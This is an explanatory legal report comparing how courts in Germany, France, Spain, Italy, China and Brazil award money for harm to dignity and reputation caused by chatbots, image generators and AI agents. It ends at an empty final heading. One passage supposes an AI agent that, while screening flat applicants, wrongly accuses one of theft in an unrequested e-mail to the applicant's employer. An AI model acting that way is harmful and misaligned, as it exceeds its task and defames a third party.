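# Compensation for harm to dignity and reputation caused by AI outputs

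## Harm to dignity and reputation, and how AI systems cause it

When someone publishes a lie about a person, or a degrading picture of them, courts in many countries can order the publisher to pay that person, even if they have lost no money. Judges developed most of the rules for these payments in cases about newspapers, broadcasters and, later, websites. People now bring the same claims over the output of chatbots and image generators, where no human may have chosen the words. Civil-law countries, such as Germany, France, Italy, Spain, China and Brazil, have comprehensive legal codes and protect the person through a group of related rights. England, the United States and other common-law countries developed their law through judges' decisions on separate wrongs, such as libel.

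### Dignitary harm

Dignitary harm is injury to a person's standing, honour, privacy, image or self-respect, apart from any financial loss or bodily injury. A woman whose colleague circulates a faked nude picture of her has suffered it, even if her salary and health are unaffected. Courts apply different rules to other kinds of harm. A shopkeeper whose bank cancels a credit line after reading a false report of insolvency suffers a financial loss. A patient who damages her liver by taking the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice suffers a bodily injury. A man who develops clinical depression after weeks of online ridicule has a psychiatric illness, which German courts count as damage to health. One false sentence can cause several kinds of harm at once. Lawyers use the term non-material damage (or moral damage) for any loss with no market price, such as distress or lost reputation.

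Harm to dignity and reputation can be grave even without financial loss. The Universität Greifswald's *Äußerungsrecht* (2026), a lecture manuscript on the German law of statements, says that people constantly adjust their behaviour to what they imagine others think of them, so a loss of standing can amount to "social death" and in extreme cases end in suicide. Companies have no such inner life, so German courts award money for non-material damage only for injury to personal, not commercial, interests.

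This report uses an invented case to test the rules. A chatbot answering questions about a schoolteacher falsely says that she has been convicted of assaulting a pupil. Forty people see the answer over 21 days. The teacher notifies the company on day 5, and the company corrects the answer on day 21.

The teacher can show that 40 people read something about her that would make most parents want their child out of her class, but nothing in the facts shows a lost salary or an illness. If she claims lost reputation, she must show that other people read the statement. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argues this for Chinese law in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026), an article on generative AI and the right to reputation. Reputation is what others think of a person, so an answer that only that person has seen cannot lower it. Cheng thinks that once a third party has seen it, the number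 of readers doesn't affect whether there is a violation.

### Personality rights

Personality rights are the civil-law rights that protect a person's name, image, honour, reputation and private life. Their legal basis varies a good deal.

Section 823 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* imposes liability on anyone who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures another's "life, body, health, freedom, property or another right". The list doesn't mention honour or reputation, so the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, recognised a general personality right as one of the "other rights". Ehmann explains in *Das Allgemeine Persönlichkeitsrecht* that the court based this right on Articles 1 and 2 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which guarantee human dignity and the free development of the personality.

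A second obstacle was that the code allowed payment for non-economic harm only where a statute provided for it. According to an older German judgment, which the University of Texas publishes in translation, the lawmakers reasoned that such harm is not normally compensated, with an exception for injury to body and health. German awards for injury to personality are therefore a judge-made exception, and courts reserve them for serious violations.

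The personality right is so open-ended that it needs limits. Breaking someone's arm is almost always wrong, but a journalist may damage someone's reputation while doing a proper job. German courts therefore decide whether a statement is unlawful by weighing the personality right against freedom of expression in each case. Truth counts heavily, so as a rule people must put up with true statements of fact, even harmful ones, but not with false ones. The claim that the teacher was convicted can be checked, and it is false, so she starts from a strong position.

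French law starts from Article 9 of the Civil Code, which gives everyone the right to respect for private life. Criminocorpus' *Code civil* traces this wording to a law of 17 July 1970. *L'article 9 du code civil* (Saint-Pau, 1999) calls the article the matrix of French personality rights because the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, had come to base the right to one's own image on it as well. Defamation mostly falls under a press statute of 1881 instead.

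China has gone furthest in codifying personality rights. Book Four of the *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2020) is devoted entirely to them. *Personality Rights in China's New Civil Code* (Wang and Xiong, 2021) connects this break with the classic structure of civil codes to rising awareness of rights and to changing technology. Article 990 lists the rights to life, health, name, likeness, reputation, honour and privacy, among others, and also protects other interests arising from personal liberty and human dignity. Some provisions are closely relevant to AI. Article 1019 forbids using information technology to falsify a person's image, and Article 1023 extends the protection of likeness to the voice. Article 1024 defines reputation as the social evaluation of a person's moral character, prestige, talent and credit.

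### What a claim for money needs

A claim for damages usually has four elements: a wrongful act, fault, causation and damage.

The wrongful act is a violation of the right that is unlawful and attributable to the defendant. In the teacher's case, the violation is plainly unlawful. It is harder to decide whether the sentence counts as the company's act, a question on which courts in Munich and Hamburg have already ruled. Fault means intention or negligence. Article 1165 of the *Civil Code of China* (2020) makes fault the general condition of liability, and Article 1166 allows liability without fault only where a statute provides for it. Nobody at the chatbot company meant to accuse the teacher, and before day 5 perhaps nobody there knew that she existed. Negligence is easier to argue for the 16 days after her notice.

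Causation is the link between the act and the harm. If a rumour about the teacher was already going round the school, the company can argue that the 40 readers would have thought badly of her anyway. Damage is the harm itself. The claimant has to put a figure on financial damage, while some codes require non-material damage to reach a certain severity. Article 1183 of the Chinese code, for example, requires serious mental distress.

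### Stopping a statement and paying for it

The teacher presumably wants the chatbot to stop making the accusation, and she may also want money. These claims have different conditions, and much of the law on AI output depends on the difference. An injunction is a court order to stop or not to repeat a statement. A court can grant one even if the defendant was not at fault, but it normally awards money only if there was fault.

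*Grundlagen des zivilrechtlichen Unterlassungsanspruchs in Deutschland und Europa* (Hofmann, 2026) describes how German lawyers organise private law around claims, meaning who can demand what from whom and on what legal basis. The basis of the injunction is section 1004 of the Civil Code. Its wording protects only property owners who have reason to fear further interference, but courts apply it by analogy to personality rights. The claimant has to show an unlawful interference and a risk that it will happen again. Courts presume that risk once a violation has occurred, and a bare promise not to repeat the violation does not remove it; the defendant has to give a binding undertaking backed by a penalty, as the Universität Greifswald manuscript sets out. The company's correction on day 21 would probably not defeat the teacher's claim to an injunction.

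A court can grant an injunction without finding the defendant at fault, because the order only requires the defendant to refrain from something in the future, and the court judges the statement on the facts at the time the claimant asks for the order. A careful publisher who had every reason to believe a story may therefore owe nothing for having printed it but still have to stop once it proves false. Even a railway that carries a magazine can be subject to an injunction, though not liable for damages, because it has the power to stop the spread. Damages shift a past loss from one person to another, and the usual justification is that the person who has to pay did something blameworthy.

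The Bundesgerichtshof's *VI ZR 426/24* (2025) shows that a person can win an injunction and still be denied compensation. A left-wing member of parliament had registered a demonstration in Leipzig against high prices. A far-right splinter party registered its own for the same time and square, and posted a flyer on Telegram that listed the politician by name under the slogan "march separately, strike together". The politician learned of the post on 1 September 2022 and obtained an injunction the next day, and the party deleted the post the day after that. The politician then sued for €10,000. The first court awarded the money, the appeal court overturned the award because the violation was not serious enough, and the Bundesgerichtshof dismissed the claim on a different ground.

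The judges reasoned that some readers would take the flyer to announce a joint action, which would injure the politician's standing, while others would take it to describe separate marches with a similar aim, which was true. One plausible reading that violates the right is enough for an injunction. When deciding whether to award money, however, the court has to adopt the plausible reading that favours the defendant, because ordering payment for an ambiguous statement would infringe freedom of expression.

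The rule matters for chatbots because they often qualify their answers. "She has a conviction for assaulting a pupil" has only one meaning. If the chatbot had written that the teacher's name "has come up in connection with" an assault case, which is ambiguous, a German court might well order the company to stop making the statement but refuse her compensation.

French and Chinese law make a similar distinction. Article 9, as translated in French Business Law's *Article 9 of the French Civil Code*, lets judges order "any measures" suitable for stopping an invasion of privacy, urgently if necessary, and "without prejudice to compensation for damage suffered". Article 997 of China's Civil Code lets a person obtain a stop order on evidence that someone is violating their personality rights, or is about to, and that delay would cause irreparable harm. China's limitation periods do not apply to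 claims for a stop order or an apology.

In practice, an injunction over AI output is easier to get than compensation. Fault is the element most open to dispute when no person chose the words, and a claimant who asks only for an injunction does not have to prove it.

### What the money is for

An award can serve three purposes. Compensation makes up for what the victim has suffered, as far as money can. Satisfaction formally acknowledges to the victim that the defendant did wrong. Prevention deters further violations by making them unprofitable. In Germany satisfaction takes priority over compensation, unlike in ordinary awards for pain after an accident. These awards also differ from a hypothetical licence fee, the price the defendant would have paid for permission to use someone's name, image or voice. The Bundesgerichtshof treats that fee as payment for a financial loss and therefore as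 a separate claim.

Prevention is the contested purpose of compensation. It entered German law through a case brought by Princess Caroline of Monaco after a magazine printed an invented interview with her. The Bundesgerichtshof found 30,000 marks too little because the publisher had deliberately used her to sell copies and the sum would hardly affect it. The Hamburg appeal court then awarded 180,000. Critics pointed out that rape victims, and parents whose children died in accidents, had received less. The Greifswald manuscript defends the result, arguing that readers buy scandal magazines knowing they are unreliable, so publishers do not lose sales by lying, but a publisher that calculates costs will respond to higher damages. This defence assumes that the publisher chose to lie for profit, so it fits the teacher's case poorly unless the company saved money by ignoring notices like hers.

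In common-law libel cases, courts traditionally presumed damage from the publication itself, so the claimant did not have to prove any. Later reforms have narrowed this presumption, including England's requirement since 2013 of serious harm to reputation and the US Supreme Court's limits based on the First Amendment.

### How a model comes to state a falsehood about a person

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of a word. The trained parameters capture statistical patterns in that writing, so the model contains no file on the schoolteacher that someone could open and correct.

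When a user types a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, the system picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Thousands of consistent texts about a head of state make true statements more probable, but a schoolteacher may be mentioned only two or three times, or not at all. The model then fills the gaps with words that usually appear together in other texts, and news reports that mention a teacher, a pupil and a court tend to be about assault. A leading question, such as what the teacher was in trouble for, makes a false accusation more likely. Later training, in which people or other models score the answers, can add to the problem by rewarding a fluent guess over "I don't know". A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Because the system usually picks fragments partly at random, the same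 question may produce different answers, and the teacher may be unable to reproduce the one that harmed her.

Cheng concludes from this that the output is legally the provider's own conduct. Developers do not intervene in each answer, but their choices of data, algorithm and training goals set the probabilities that produce it. This is a good argument that the provider acted, but it does less to show that the provider was careless about any particular sentence, so Cheng treats fault as a separate requirement.

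Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The system sends a query to a search engine, copies text from the pages it finds into the model's input, and has the model write a summary. This supplies facts that the model lacks, but it can also cause other kinds of error. The search may return pages about two people with the same name, and the summary may merge them. A court report names the judge, the defendant, the witnesses and sometimes the reporter, and a summary can attribute the crime to the wrong person. The summary may also replace "accused" with "convicted", omit a later acquittal because the search missed the page that reported it, or repeat a false claim from a source.

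The summary can also contain statements that appear in none of its sources. Cheng reports that American scholars distinguish systems that copy passages directly from a page, like the excerpts in ordinary search results, from systems that use the retrieved pages as raw material and may still generate unsupported content. With the second kind, links beneath the answer do not guarantee that the linked pages support it.

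### Three patterns

The teacher's case follows a pattern in which a user asks an honest question and the system adds a defamatory falsehood to its answer. The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. According to Cheng, Walters lost because the court found that the output could not reasonably be read as a statement of fact and that he had not shown OpenAI was at fault.

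Harm can also come from an image or voice that a user asks an AI system to generate. In a case before the Beijing Internet Court, which Cheng also describes, a man took the profile photo of a fellow member of a photography chat group, used an AI program to turn it into a cartoon with bared breasts, and posted the result to the group. After being asked repeatedly to stop, he generated another image, with a deformed body, and sent it to the victim privately. The court regarded the program as a tool and held the man liable for the injury to reputation. His intention was obvious because he had decided to make and post the picture, knowing how many people would see it. Fault was therefore easier to establish than in the teacher's claim. Such cases leave open whether the company behind the tool should also pay compensation.

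In the remaining pattern, an AI agent causes harm by acting. An agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes a series of steps towards a goal, such as sending e-mails, filling in forms or publishing posts, without a person approving each one. For example, a landlord might tell an agent to screen applicants for a flat. The agent confuses one applicant with a convicted thief and, while checking references, e-mails the accusation to the applicant's employer. The e-mail goes out under the landlord's name, although the landlord chose neither the words nor the recipient. A chatbot makes a false statement in answer to someone's question, whereas this agent sent one to an employer who had asked nothing and whose opinion matters a great deal to the applicant.

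## When courts award money for harm to dignity

The schoolteacher and the flat applicant have both suffered a wrong, but in several countries that alone does not entitle them to money. Spanish law presumes that an unlawful attack on someone's honour has caused harm, but German courts award money only if the attack was serious enough, and Chinese courts only if the victim's distress was serious enough. Judges developed the German test contrary to the wording of the civil code.

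### How German judges came to award money

Until after the Second World War, a victim of defamation in Germany normally went to a criminal court, which could fine the offender but could not award the victim substantial damages. The civil courts were little help, because section 253 of the Civil Code barred compensation for non-material harm unless a statute provided for it.

The Bundesgerichtshof first got round section 253 in 1958, in the Herrenreiter ("gentleman rider") case. A company had used a photograph of a well-known horseman jumping a hurdle, without his permission, to advertise a sexual stimulant. He had lost no money. The appeal court had presented its award as compensation for economic loss, but the Bundesgerichtshof objected that the rider was really claiming satisfaction for an attack on his personality. It allowed that claim by analogy with the code's rule on pain and suffering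 after bodily injury. The analogy was weak, because the word "only" in section 253 rules analogies out, and the court later abandoned it and relied on the constitution instead.

A 1961 judgment, which the University of Texas publishes in translation, contains the fuller argument. A law professor had brought a ginseng root back from Korea for a pharmacologist friend. A popular article then wrongly described him as one of Europe's best-known ginseng researchers, and a company selling a ginseng tonic cited him as an authority in advertising that also hinted the tonic was an aphrodisiac. He won 8,000 marks. The judges reasoned that the constitution puts human dignity first, and that if civil law never awarded money for attacks on dignity, it would give up "the strongest and often only instrument" for making people respect it.

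The dispute reached Germany's constitutional court in a case about Princess Soraya, the divorced wife of the Shah of Iran. In April 1961 an illustrated weekly ran a front-page interview with her about her private life. A freelance journalist had invented all of it, and the publisher had not checked whether the interview took place. The civil courts awarded her 15,000 marks. According to an account reproduced by the University of Texas, the publisher accepted that personality rights exist but argued that judges had usurped the legislature's power by awarding money for violations of them, and that the award infringed press freedom.

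Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in 1973. It reasoned that statutes are never complete and that a judge may find law in the constitutional order as a whole that the written text does not adequately express. In the headnote of *BVerfGE 34, 269-293* (1973), the court was more cautious, approving money for non-material harm only where the violation is serious. Judges who award money where the code forbids it can probably defend their rulings more easily if they do so only in serious cases.

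### The German test today

The Munich appeal court restated the test in June 2026, in a case published as *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag wegen Berichterstattung über angebliche Kontakte zu russischen Geheimdienstkreisen* (OLG München, 2026). A claimant gets money if the defendant was at fault, the interference was serious, and nothing else can adequately remedy the harm. Seriousness depends on all the circumstances, especially how widely the statement spread, how long the damage lasts, why the defendant acted and how much the defendant was to blame.

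The role of fault in this test has varied. In the ginseng case, the judges wrote that money is generally due if the fault was serious *or* the injury objectively significant. The Texas account of the Soraya litigation instead lists a substantial injury *and* sufficient blame as separate conditions. The current formula weighs everything together. The difference matters a good deal for the teacher because nobody at the chatbot company chose to harm her. If grave fault were a separate condition, she would almost certainly get nothing for the days before her notice. In an overall assessment, a very grave accusation can make up for modest fault.

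The claimant in Munich did not meet the condition that nothing else can repair the harm. In October 2022 a satirical programme on the public broadcaster ZDF led viewers to believe that the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency had knowingly been in contact with Russian intelligence. Eleven days later the interior minister barred him from his duties, and the ministry later moved him to another post. In April 2023 it announced that the accusations were unfounded. The judges accepted that the violation was serious and that the broadcaster had badly neglected its journalistic duties, and they upheld injunctions against it. They still refused him money, chiefly because he had waited until August 2023 to write to the broadcaster and until September to sue. He had never applied for an interim injunction, which he could realistically have obtained within a week and shown to his minister.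 The judges concluded that someone who waits that long without good reason can evidently live with the statements.

Under this condition, a claimant who does not promptly seek an injunction may lose compensation, but if the claimant obtains one, the court may decide that it is enough. OLG München noted that a court order already won can reduce the claim and in doubtful cases exclude it.

Victims may not learn of a chatbot's false answer for months, but not knowing is presumably a good reason for delay. The teacher wrote to the company on day 5, so delay will not count against her if she also goes to court within weeks. She also has a good argument that an injunction does not repair the harm. A newspaper's retraction reaches roughly the people who read the original story, but a corrected chatbot answer reaches only people who ask again. Unless the company can identify the 40 readers and write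 to them, they will go on believing that she assaulted a child.

### The Leipzig flyer

The case the Bundesgerichtshof (2025) decided on 29 July, about a left-wing politician named on a far-right party's flyer, shows how judges weigh the seriousness of harm. The Dresden appeal court overturned his €10,000 award, although it agreed that the flyer falsely presented him as allied with extremists and that this seriously harmed his reputation.

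The judges still found the violation too slight to justify awarding money, for three reasons. The flyer made it look as if the politician had tolerated the extremists' support, not sought it. It was online for only about two days, though by his own figures 65,100 people saw it. Most readers of the Telegram channel were presumably supporters of the party that ran it, so his own potential voters were unlikely to think worse of him.

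The Dresden judges considered who was reading as well as how many. That may help the teacher, who had only 40 readers compared with 65,100, because people who ask a chatbot about a particular schoolteacher are likely to be parents, colleagues or a head deciding whether to hire her. The accusation also concerns the core of her profession, which is one of the reasons the Munich judges gave for calling the broadcast serious.

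The Bundesgerichtshof did not decide the question of gravity and dismissed the claim because the flyer was ambiguous. German courts interpret a text as an unbiased, reasonable average reader would. They start from the wording, consider any context the reader can see, and discard far-fetched interpretations. A text is ambiguous if such readers notice more than one meaning, or if substantial groups of them understand it differently. The flyer's list of names looked like a list of speakers at one joint rally, but the slogan and a line saying that all the *rallies* had permission suggested separate events. Some readers would also have thought it very unlikely that leading leftists were cooperating with the far right.

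A court must adopt the reading that favours the defendant before it awards money or orders a retraction or correction. The constitutional court explained in 2005, in a case about the politician Manfred Stolpe, that injunctions follow a different rule because a speaker under an injunction can still make the point in clearer words. Payment punishes the speaker for a meaning that he or she may not have intended, and it makes other people afraid to speak.

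In the July 2025 judgment, the Bundesgerichtshof also held that people can bring a claim under Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives damages for breaches of the regulation, alongside a claim under national law for violation of the personality right. It rejected the Dresden judges' view that Article 82 covered only complaints about how someone had obtained information, not about its publication. The politician gained nothing from this, because EU law lets member states exempt journalism and the Bundesgerichtshof applied the German exemption to the party's Telegram channel.

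They read that exemption broadly, but it still requires some editorial work on the content and an aim of informing the public. A chatbot company would struggle to show either for an automatic reply to one person's question. The teacher can therefore probably bring both claims, which helps her because EU law doesn't require the harm to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

### What the ambiguity rule does to hedged answers

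Chatbots qualify their answers in several ways, and the rule treats them differently. Vague wording helps the company most, because it leaves room for an innocent meaning. For example, if a chatbot says the teacher's name "has come up in connection with" an assault case, she may have been a witness.

Adding words of doubt to an accusation helps much less. "She was reportedly convicted" clearly expresses a suspicion. German law allows people to publish a suspicion on a matter of public concern if they have a minimum of evidence, research it carefully and don't present guilt as settled. They must normally also ask the person for comment. The Munich appeal judges applied these rules to two items on ZDF's website and banned both, although one stated only that the official "is said to have had" contacts with Russian intelligence circles. A chatbot that invents the teacher's conviction has no evidence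 and has not asked her for comment. Phrasing the accusation as a question doesn't protect against liability either. The offending lines in the broadcast were questions, and the judges read them as assertions.

A general warning that AI can make mistakes concerns how far to trust an answer and does not give its wording a second meaning. The regional court in Munich considered a similar issue in LG München I (2026), where two publishing companies sued over the AI summaries in Google's search results. A search for the name of their online shop together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an answer that began "Yes" and accused them of dubious business practices. Google argued that users know they cannot trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it by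 further research, and added that the summary had contained no hint that it might be unreliable. A company that places such a hint beside each answer could try to rely on this remark, but its argument would still concern how much readers believed the answer rather than what the words meant.

The rule could give developers an incentive to train their models to hint at accusations instead of stating them. A parent who reads that a teacher's name "has come up" in an assault case may well move the child, yet under the rule the company owes the teacher nothing. In the rule's defence, vague words usually do less damage than plain ones, and a court can still grant an injunction.

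But the rule exists to protect people's freedom to speak, and that reason is weaker when no person formed the opinion. LG München I gave the AI summary's opinions less weight than a human's for this reason, treating the service mainly as a business activity. The publishers had asked only for an injunction, so the court did not have to decide whether ambiguous AI text deserves the favourable reading when a claimant seeks money, but there is a good case that it does not.

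### France, Spain and Brazil

French courts can award money for an invasion of privacy even if it was not serious. The Cour de cassation held on 5 November 1996 that the mere finding of an invasion gives the victim a right to reparation under Article 9 of the Civil Code. Judges sometimes award only a symbolic euro. The teacher would have trouble using this rule, though, because a false report of a conviction attacks her honour. Such cases mostly fall under the press statute of 1881, which generally gives her only three months from publication to sue.

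Spain covers honour, privacy and image in one statute, Organic Law 1/1982. Article 9.3 presumes harm whenever the claimant proves an unlawful intrusion. The Spanish Supreme Court treats this presumption as irrebuttable, for instance in claims by people whom a company has wrongly listed on a register of bad debtors. Those cases resemble the teacher's, since a firm's system gives a damaging falsehood to the few people who look the victim up. Under the same paragraph, the judge considers the seriousness of the injury and the size of the audience only when setting the sum. A Spanish court could therefore award the teacher less because only 40 people read the answer, but it could not reject her claim for that reason.

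Brazil's constitution guarantees compensation for moral damage when someone violates a person's privacy, honour or image. Brazilian judges often treat the damage as *in re ipsa*, meaning that it follows from the act itself. The best-known example is Precedent 403 of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), the highest court for federal statute law. Under this precedent, claimants don't have to prove loss if someone has published their image for commercial purposes without permission. Courts refuse money for what they call mere annoyance, but telling people that a teacher assaulted a pupil is much more serious than that. In 2023 an STJ panel also declined to presume moral damage from a leak of ordinary personal data.

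### Italy and China

Italy's Civil Code, like Germany's, allows compensation for non-material harm only in cases the law provides for. In judgment no. 26972 of 11 November 2008, the joint chambers of the Corte di Cassazione held that these cases include serious violations of inviolable constitutional rights that cause more than trivial harm. They also held that the violation is not itself the harm, so a claimant must show the harm that resulted from it.

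Claimants can prove harm by presumption. In a 2017 defamation case (judgment no. 25420), the court said a judge may infer harm from the spread of the text, the seriousness of the offence and the victim's social position. The teacher could point to her position in the school, the nature of the accusation and, with less force, the text's 40 readers.

In Italy, a claimant must show a serious violation unless the wrong is also a crime. Defamation is a crime there only if it is intentional. A person suing an editor who knowingly printed a false accusation therefore does not have to show a serious violation, but a person suing a chatbot company that did not intend the defamation probably does.

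Article 1183 of China's Civil Code allows compensation for mental distress only if the distress is serious. German judges look mainly at outward facts such as reach, duration and motive, whereas the Chinese wording focuses on what the victim went through. If the teacher can document sleeplessness, treatment or weeks off work, she may do better in China than the number of people who saw the sentence would suggest. A more resilient claimant might do worse over the same sentence. Claimants whose distress isn't serious enough can still ask for an apology and for measures to restore their reputation.

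### Companies and associations

The German claimants against AI companies so far include organisations as well as individuals. Besides the two publishers in Munich, the campaigning association Campact obtained an order from the regional court in Hamburg (LG Hamburg, 2025) against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. According to heise's news report *LG Hamburg*, Grok had falsely claimed that taxpayers' money financed the association. Both the Munich and Hamburg cases were about injunctions.

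The publishers could sue because German law gives a company a personality right where a statement affects its standing as an employer or a business. But German courts award money for non-material harm only where personal interests are injured, so the publishers would have had to prove financial loss to get damages. They could perhaps have done so under section 824 of the Civil Code, which covers false statements of fact that endanger someone's credit or livelihood. They could not have used the data protection claim, because the regulation protects only natural persons.

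Campact is a harder case because its reputation is political, so the contrast between personal and business interests does not quite fit. Its claim would probably fail too, because German awards are meant mainly to give the victim satisfaction, and an association has no feelings to satisfy, although its members do.

Other countries are more generous to companies. Brazil's Precedent 227 states that a legal person can suffer moral damage. Italy's Corte di Cassazione allowed companies to claim non-material damage for injury to their image in 2007. The commercial chamber of the French Cour de cassation accepted in 2012 that a company can suffer moral harm, although French law limits the right to private life to human beings. Spain's Constitutional Court extended the right to honour to companies in 1995. China takes the same position as Germany. Article 1183 refers to natural persons, and the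 Supreme People's Court has instructed judges not to award organisations money for mental harm.

The disagreement is largely about what non-material damage is. If it means suffering, a company cannot have any, but if it means every loss that has no market price, a publisher that people wrongly believe is a fraudster has lost something even if its sales don't fall. The wider meaning would spare companies the difficulty of tracing a lost order to one AI summary, but it would also give large businesses another legal tool to use against their critics.

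### Should small wrongs go unpaid?

The ginseng judgment of 1961 contains the classic defence of awarding money only for serious violations of the personality right. The limits of that right are unclear, and many statements fall close to the line between fair comment and unlawful attack. The judges feared that if every minor violation led to an award, people would use trivial injuries to make a profit, and the award would lose its meaning as satisfaction. Harm to honour is also harder to value in money than bodily injury. The judges noted that Swiss law, which had protected personality for longer, also limited such awards to serious cases.

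The scale of AI use adds an argument against compensating every small harm. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users makes small mistakes about people every day, and if each one entitled someone to money, the cost of handling claims could exceed the harm. Companies might also stop their systems from answering questions about private individuals, though some people would welcome that.

One objection to a seriousness threshold is that it lets defendants commit small wrongs without paying. Because the threshold applies to each victim separately, a newspaper that gravely defames one person pays, while a company whose AI system slightly defames ten thousand people may pay none of them, even if it has done more harm in total. German judges say that awards should deter as well as console, but under this rule they would do little to deter such a company.

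A defendant that owes no damages can still face other costs. LG München I ordered Google to pay 80 per cent of the court costs and of the publishers' legal costs, and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction. But those costs arise only if somebody sues, and people with small injuries and no prospect of compensation seldom will.

French and Spanish publishers have worked for decades under a system that allows small claims and awards small sums, so the fear of a flood of claims looks overstated, at least for the press. The threshold also doesn't have to protect a company that ignores a complaint. The 1961 judges called the tonic maker especially reckless because it kept advertising after the professor's warning, and they treated this as a reason for a higher award. A German court could treat the 16 days after the teacher's notice in the same way and find the violation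 serious. But if the company answered a complaint within the hour, the person would still get nothing for what people had read before then.

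## How courts set the amount

A court that decides to award money for harm to someone's dignity or reputation has no repair bill on which to base the amount. Courts have instead used lists of factors, tables of past awards, the price of a licence and the defendant's profit, and have sometimes awarded a single euro. The amount depends heavily on the method, and often on the judge.

### Germany: factors without a table

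German judges estimate the sum freely. They look again at the circumstances that made the violation serious, such as its reach and the degree of fault. The sum must not disproportionately restrict press freedom. Judges usually give a figure without explaining how much each factor contributed.

Early awards were modest. At the official conversion rate, and ignoring inflation, the ginseng professor won about €4,100 and Princess Soraya about €7,700, while Caroline of Monaco later won about €92,000 in Hamburg.

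The largest claims since then have shrunk on appeal. Jörg Kachelmann, a television weatherman, was acquitted of rape in 2011. He accused the Axel Springer group, which publishes the tabloid *Bild*, of running a press campaign against him and claimed at least €2.25 million (Burbach and Tesch, 2016). The Cologne regional court rejected the campaign allegation but awarded him €635,000, then a record according to DW's *'Bild' owner to pay 'record sum' to ex-weatherman* (2015). The appeal court cut the sum to €395,000 and refused a further appeal (DW, *Damages for Jörg Kachelmann reduced*, 2016).

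Former chancellor Helmut Kohl was awarded even more, but the money was never paid. A journalist had published, without Kohl's consent, blunt remarks Kohl had made about other public figures in their private conversations. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, Kohl sued for €5 million, and in April 2017 the Cologne regional court awarded him €1 million. *Witwe von Helmut Kohl kämpft erneut gegen Enthüllungsbuch* (stol.it) calls this the highest compensation in German legal history. Kohl died that June, before the judgment became final. His widow continued the claim as his heir, but the Cologne appeal court dismissed it (Justiz NRW, 2018). Because the money serves chiefly as satisfaction for the victim, the claim normally ends when the victim dies. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2022) declined to hear the widow's complaint.

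Kachelmann's €395,000 is therefore a better guide to the top of the German range. A chatbot case is unlikely to lead to an award near that amount, because Kachelmann sued over a long series of articles that editors had chosen to print.

German courts also keep illness out of this calculation. Under the Bundesgerichtshof's *VI ZR 1370/20* (2024), a claimant whose health suffers must claim for that separately, as pain and suffering, and cannot use the illness to argue that the violation of personality rights was more serious. If the teacher became clinically depressed, she would have two claims, and the court would set a separate amount for each.

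Chinese judges also weigh several factors, but the Supreme People's Court has put theirs in writing. They consider fault, the manner and purpose of the act, its consequences, the defendant's profit and ability to pay, and the local standard of living. Because living standards differ, the same false statement may lead to a larger award in Shanghai than in a poor rural county.

### The Milan table

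A Milan working group of the Osservatorio sulla Giustizia Civile, a forum on civil justice, tried to make defamation awards more predictable. It collected 89 judgments from 2014 to 2017 (41 from Milan, 26 from Rome and 22 from twelve other courts) and sorted them into five bands. The Tribunale di Milano publishes the 2024 edition of the bands, which raises the earlier sums by about 17.5 per cent for inflation.

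| Gravity | Award | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | €1,175 to €11,750 | Little-known author, minimal spread, low fault, correction |
| Modest | €11,750 to €23,498 | One episode with limited spread, modest fault |
| Medium | €23,498 to €35,247 | Serious attack on personal or professional standing, national or significant local spread |
| High | €35,247 to €58,745 | Well-known author, wide spread, grave discredit such as an alleged crime, strong fault |
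| Exceptional | Over €58,745 | None listed |

The judge compares the case with the features of each band, then chooses a band and a point within it. An early correction, an already damaged reputation or a long wait before suing lowers the sum. In press cases that amount to a crime, a 1948 statute lets the victim claim a further sum, which the judges in the sample tended to set at between an eighth and a third of the damages.

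The same publication's tables for bodily injury use a formula. The judge multiplies a value per percentage point of disability by the percentage and by a factor for age. A 51-year-old with a permanent 10 per cent disability receives €3,291.62 × 10 × 0.75, or about €24,700, before any adjustment for individual circumstances. This is roughly the bottom of the medium band for defamation. A reader can recalculate the injury figure, but the defamation table assigns no weights to its factors. If the accusation belongs in the high band and the readership in the slight one, the table has no rule for combining them.

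Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione, has also ruled inconsistently on whether judges must use the table. According to Foroeuropeo's *Diritto di cronaca* (2024), its First Section held in March 2024 that courts must assess press defamation by the Milan criteria, but may make corrections. According to Foroeuropeo's *Valutazione e liquidazione* (2025), the Third Section called the table a mere proposal in September 2025, which judges may ignore or apply in part. It upheld an award of €10,000, the top of the lowest band in the older edition, although the judge had considered only some of the listed circumstances.

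### Brazil's two stages

Brazilian statutes once contained fixed tariffs for moral damage, but the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) found them unreasonable and refused to follow them. STJ's *O método bifásico para fixação de indenizações por dano moral* (2018) describes the two-stage method that the court set out in 2011 to replace them. To treat like cases alike, the judge first identifies the injured interest, such as honour or privacy, and takes a base sum from earlier rulings on similar facts. The judge then raises or lowers that sum to allow for anything unusual in the case, considering the gravity of the event, the defendant's fault, any fault of the victim and the parties' finances.

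In the 2011 case, a woman had been put on a register of debtors without warning. The lower court awarded her 300 reais. The STJ raised this to 20 minimum wages, more than thirty times as much, to bring it into line with its precedents. Brazilian judges often compare awards in minimum wages because inflation makes older sums in reais misleading.

In a later case, third parties had posted intimate photographs of a girl and her boyfriend on the internet. The STJ raised her award from 30 minimum wages to 130, then worth 114,400 reais. The judges relied on the intent to defame her, her age, the psychological harm and the permanence of material posted online.

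The method depends on the choice of comparable cases. A chatbot's false accusation resembles a wrong entry on a debtors' register, as the Spanish cases suggest, but it also resembles defamation on the internet, for which awards may be much higher. The method does not determine which group to use. *O método bifásico do cálculo dos danos extrapatrimoniais* (Borgarelli, 2019) discusses a ruling that repeats the two stages almost word for word, so the formula is well established. It is less clear whether judges follow it. Brusco (2020), in a master's dissertation, concluded that they still needed to put it into practice.

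### Licence fees, profits and the single euro

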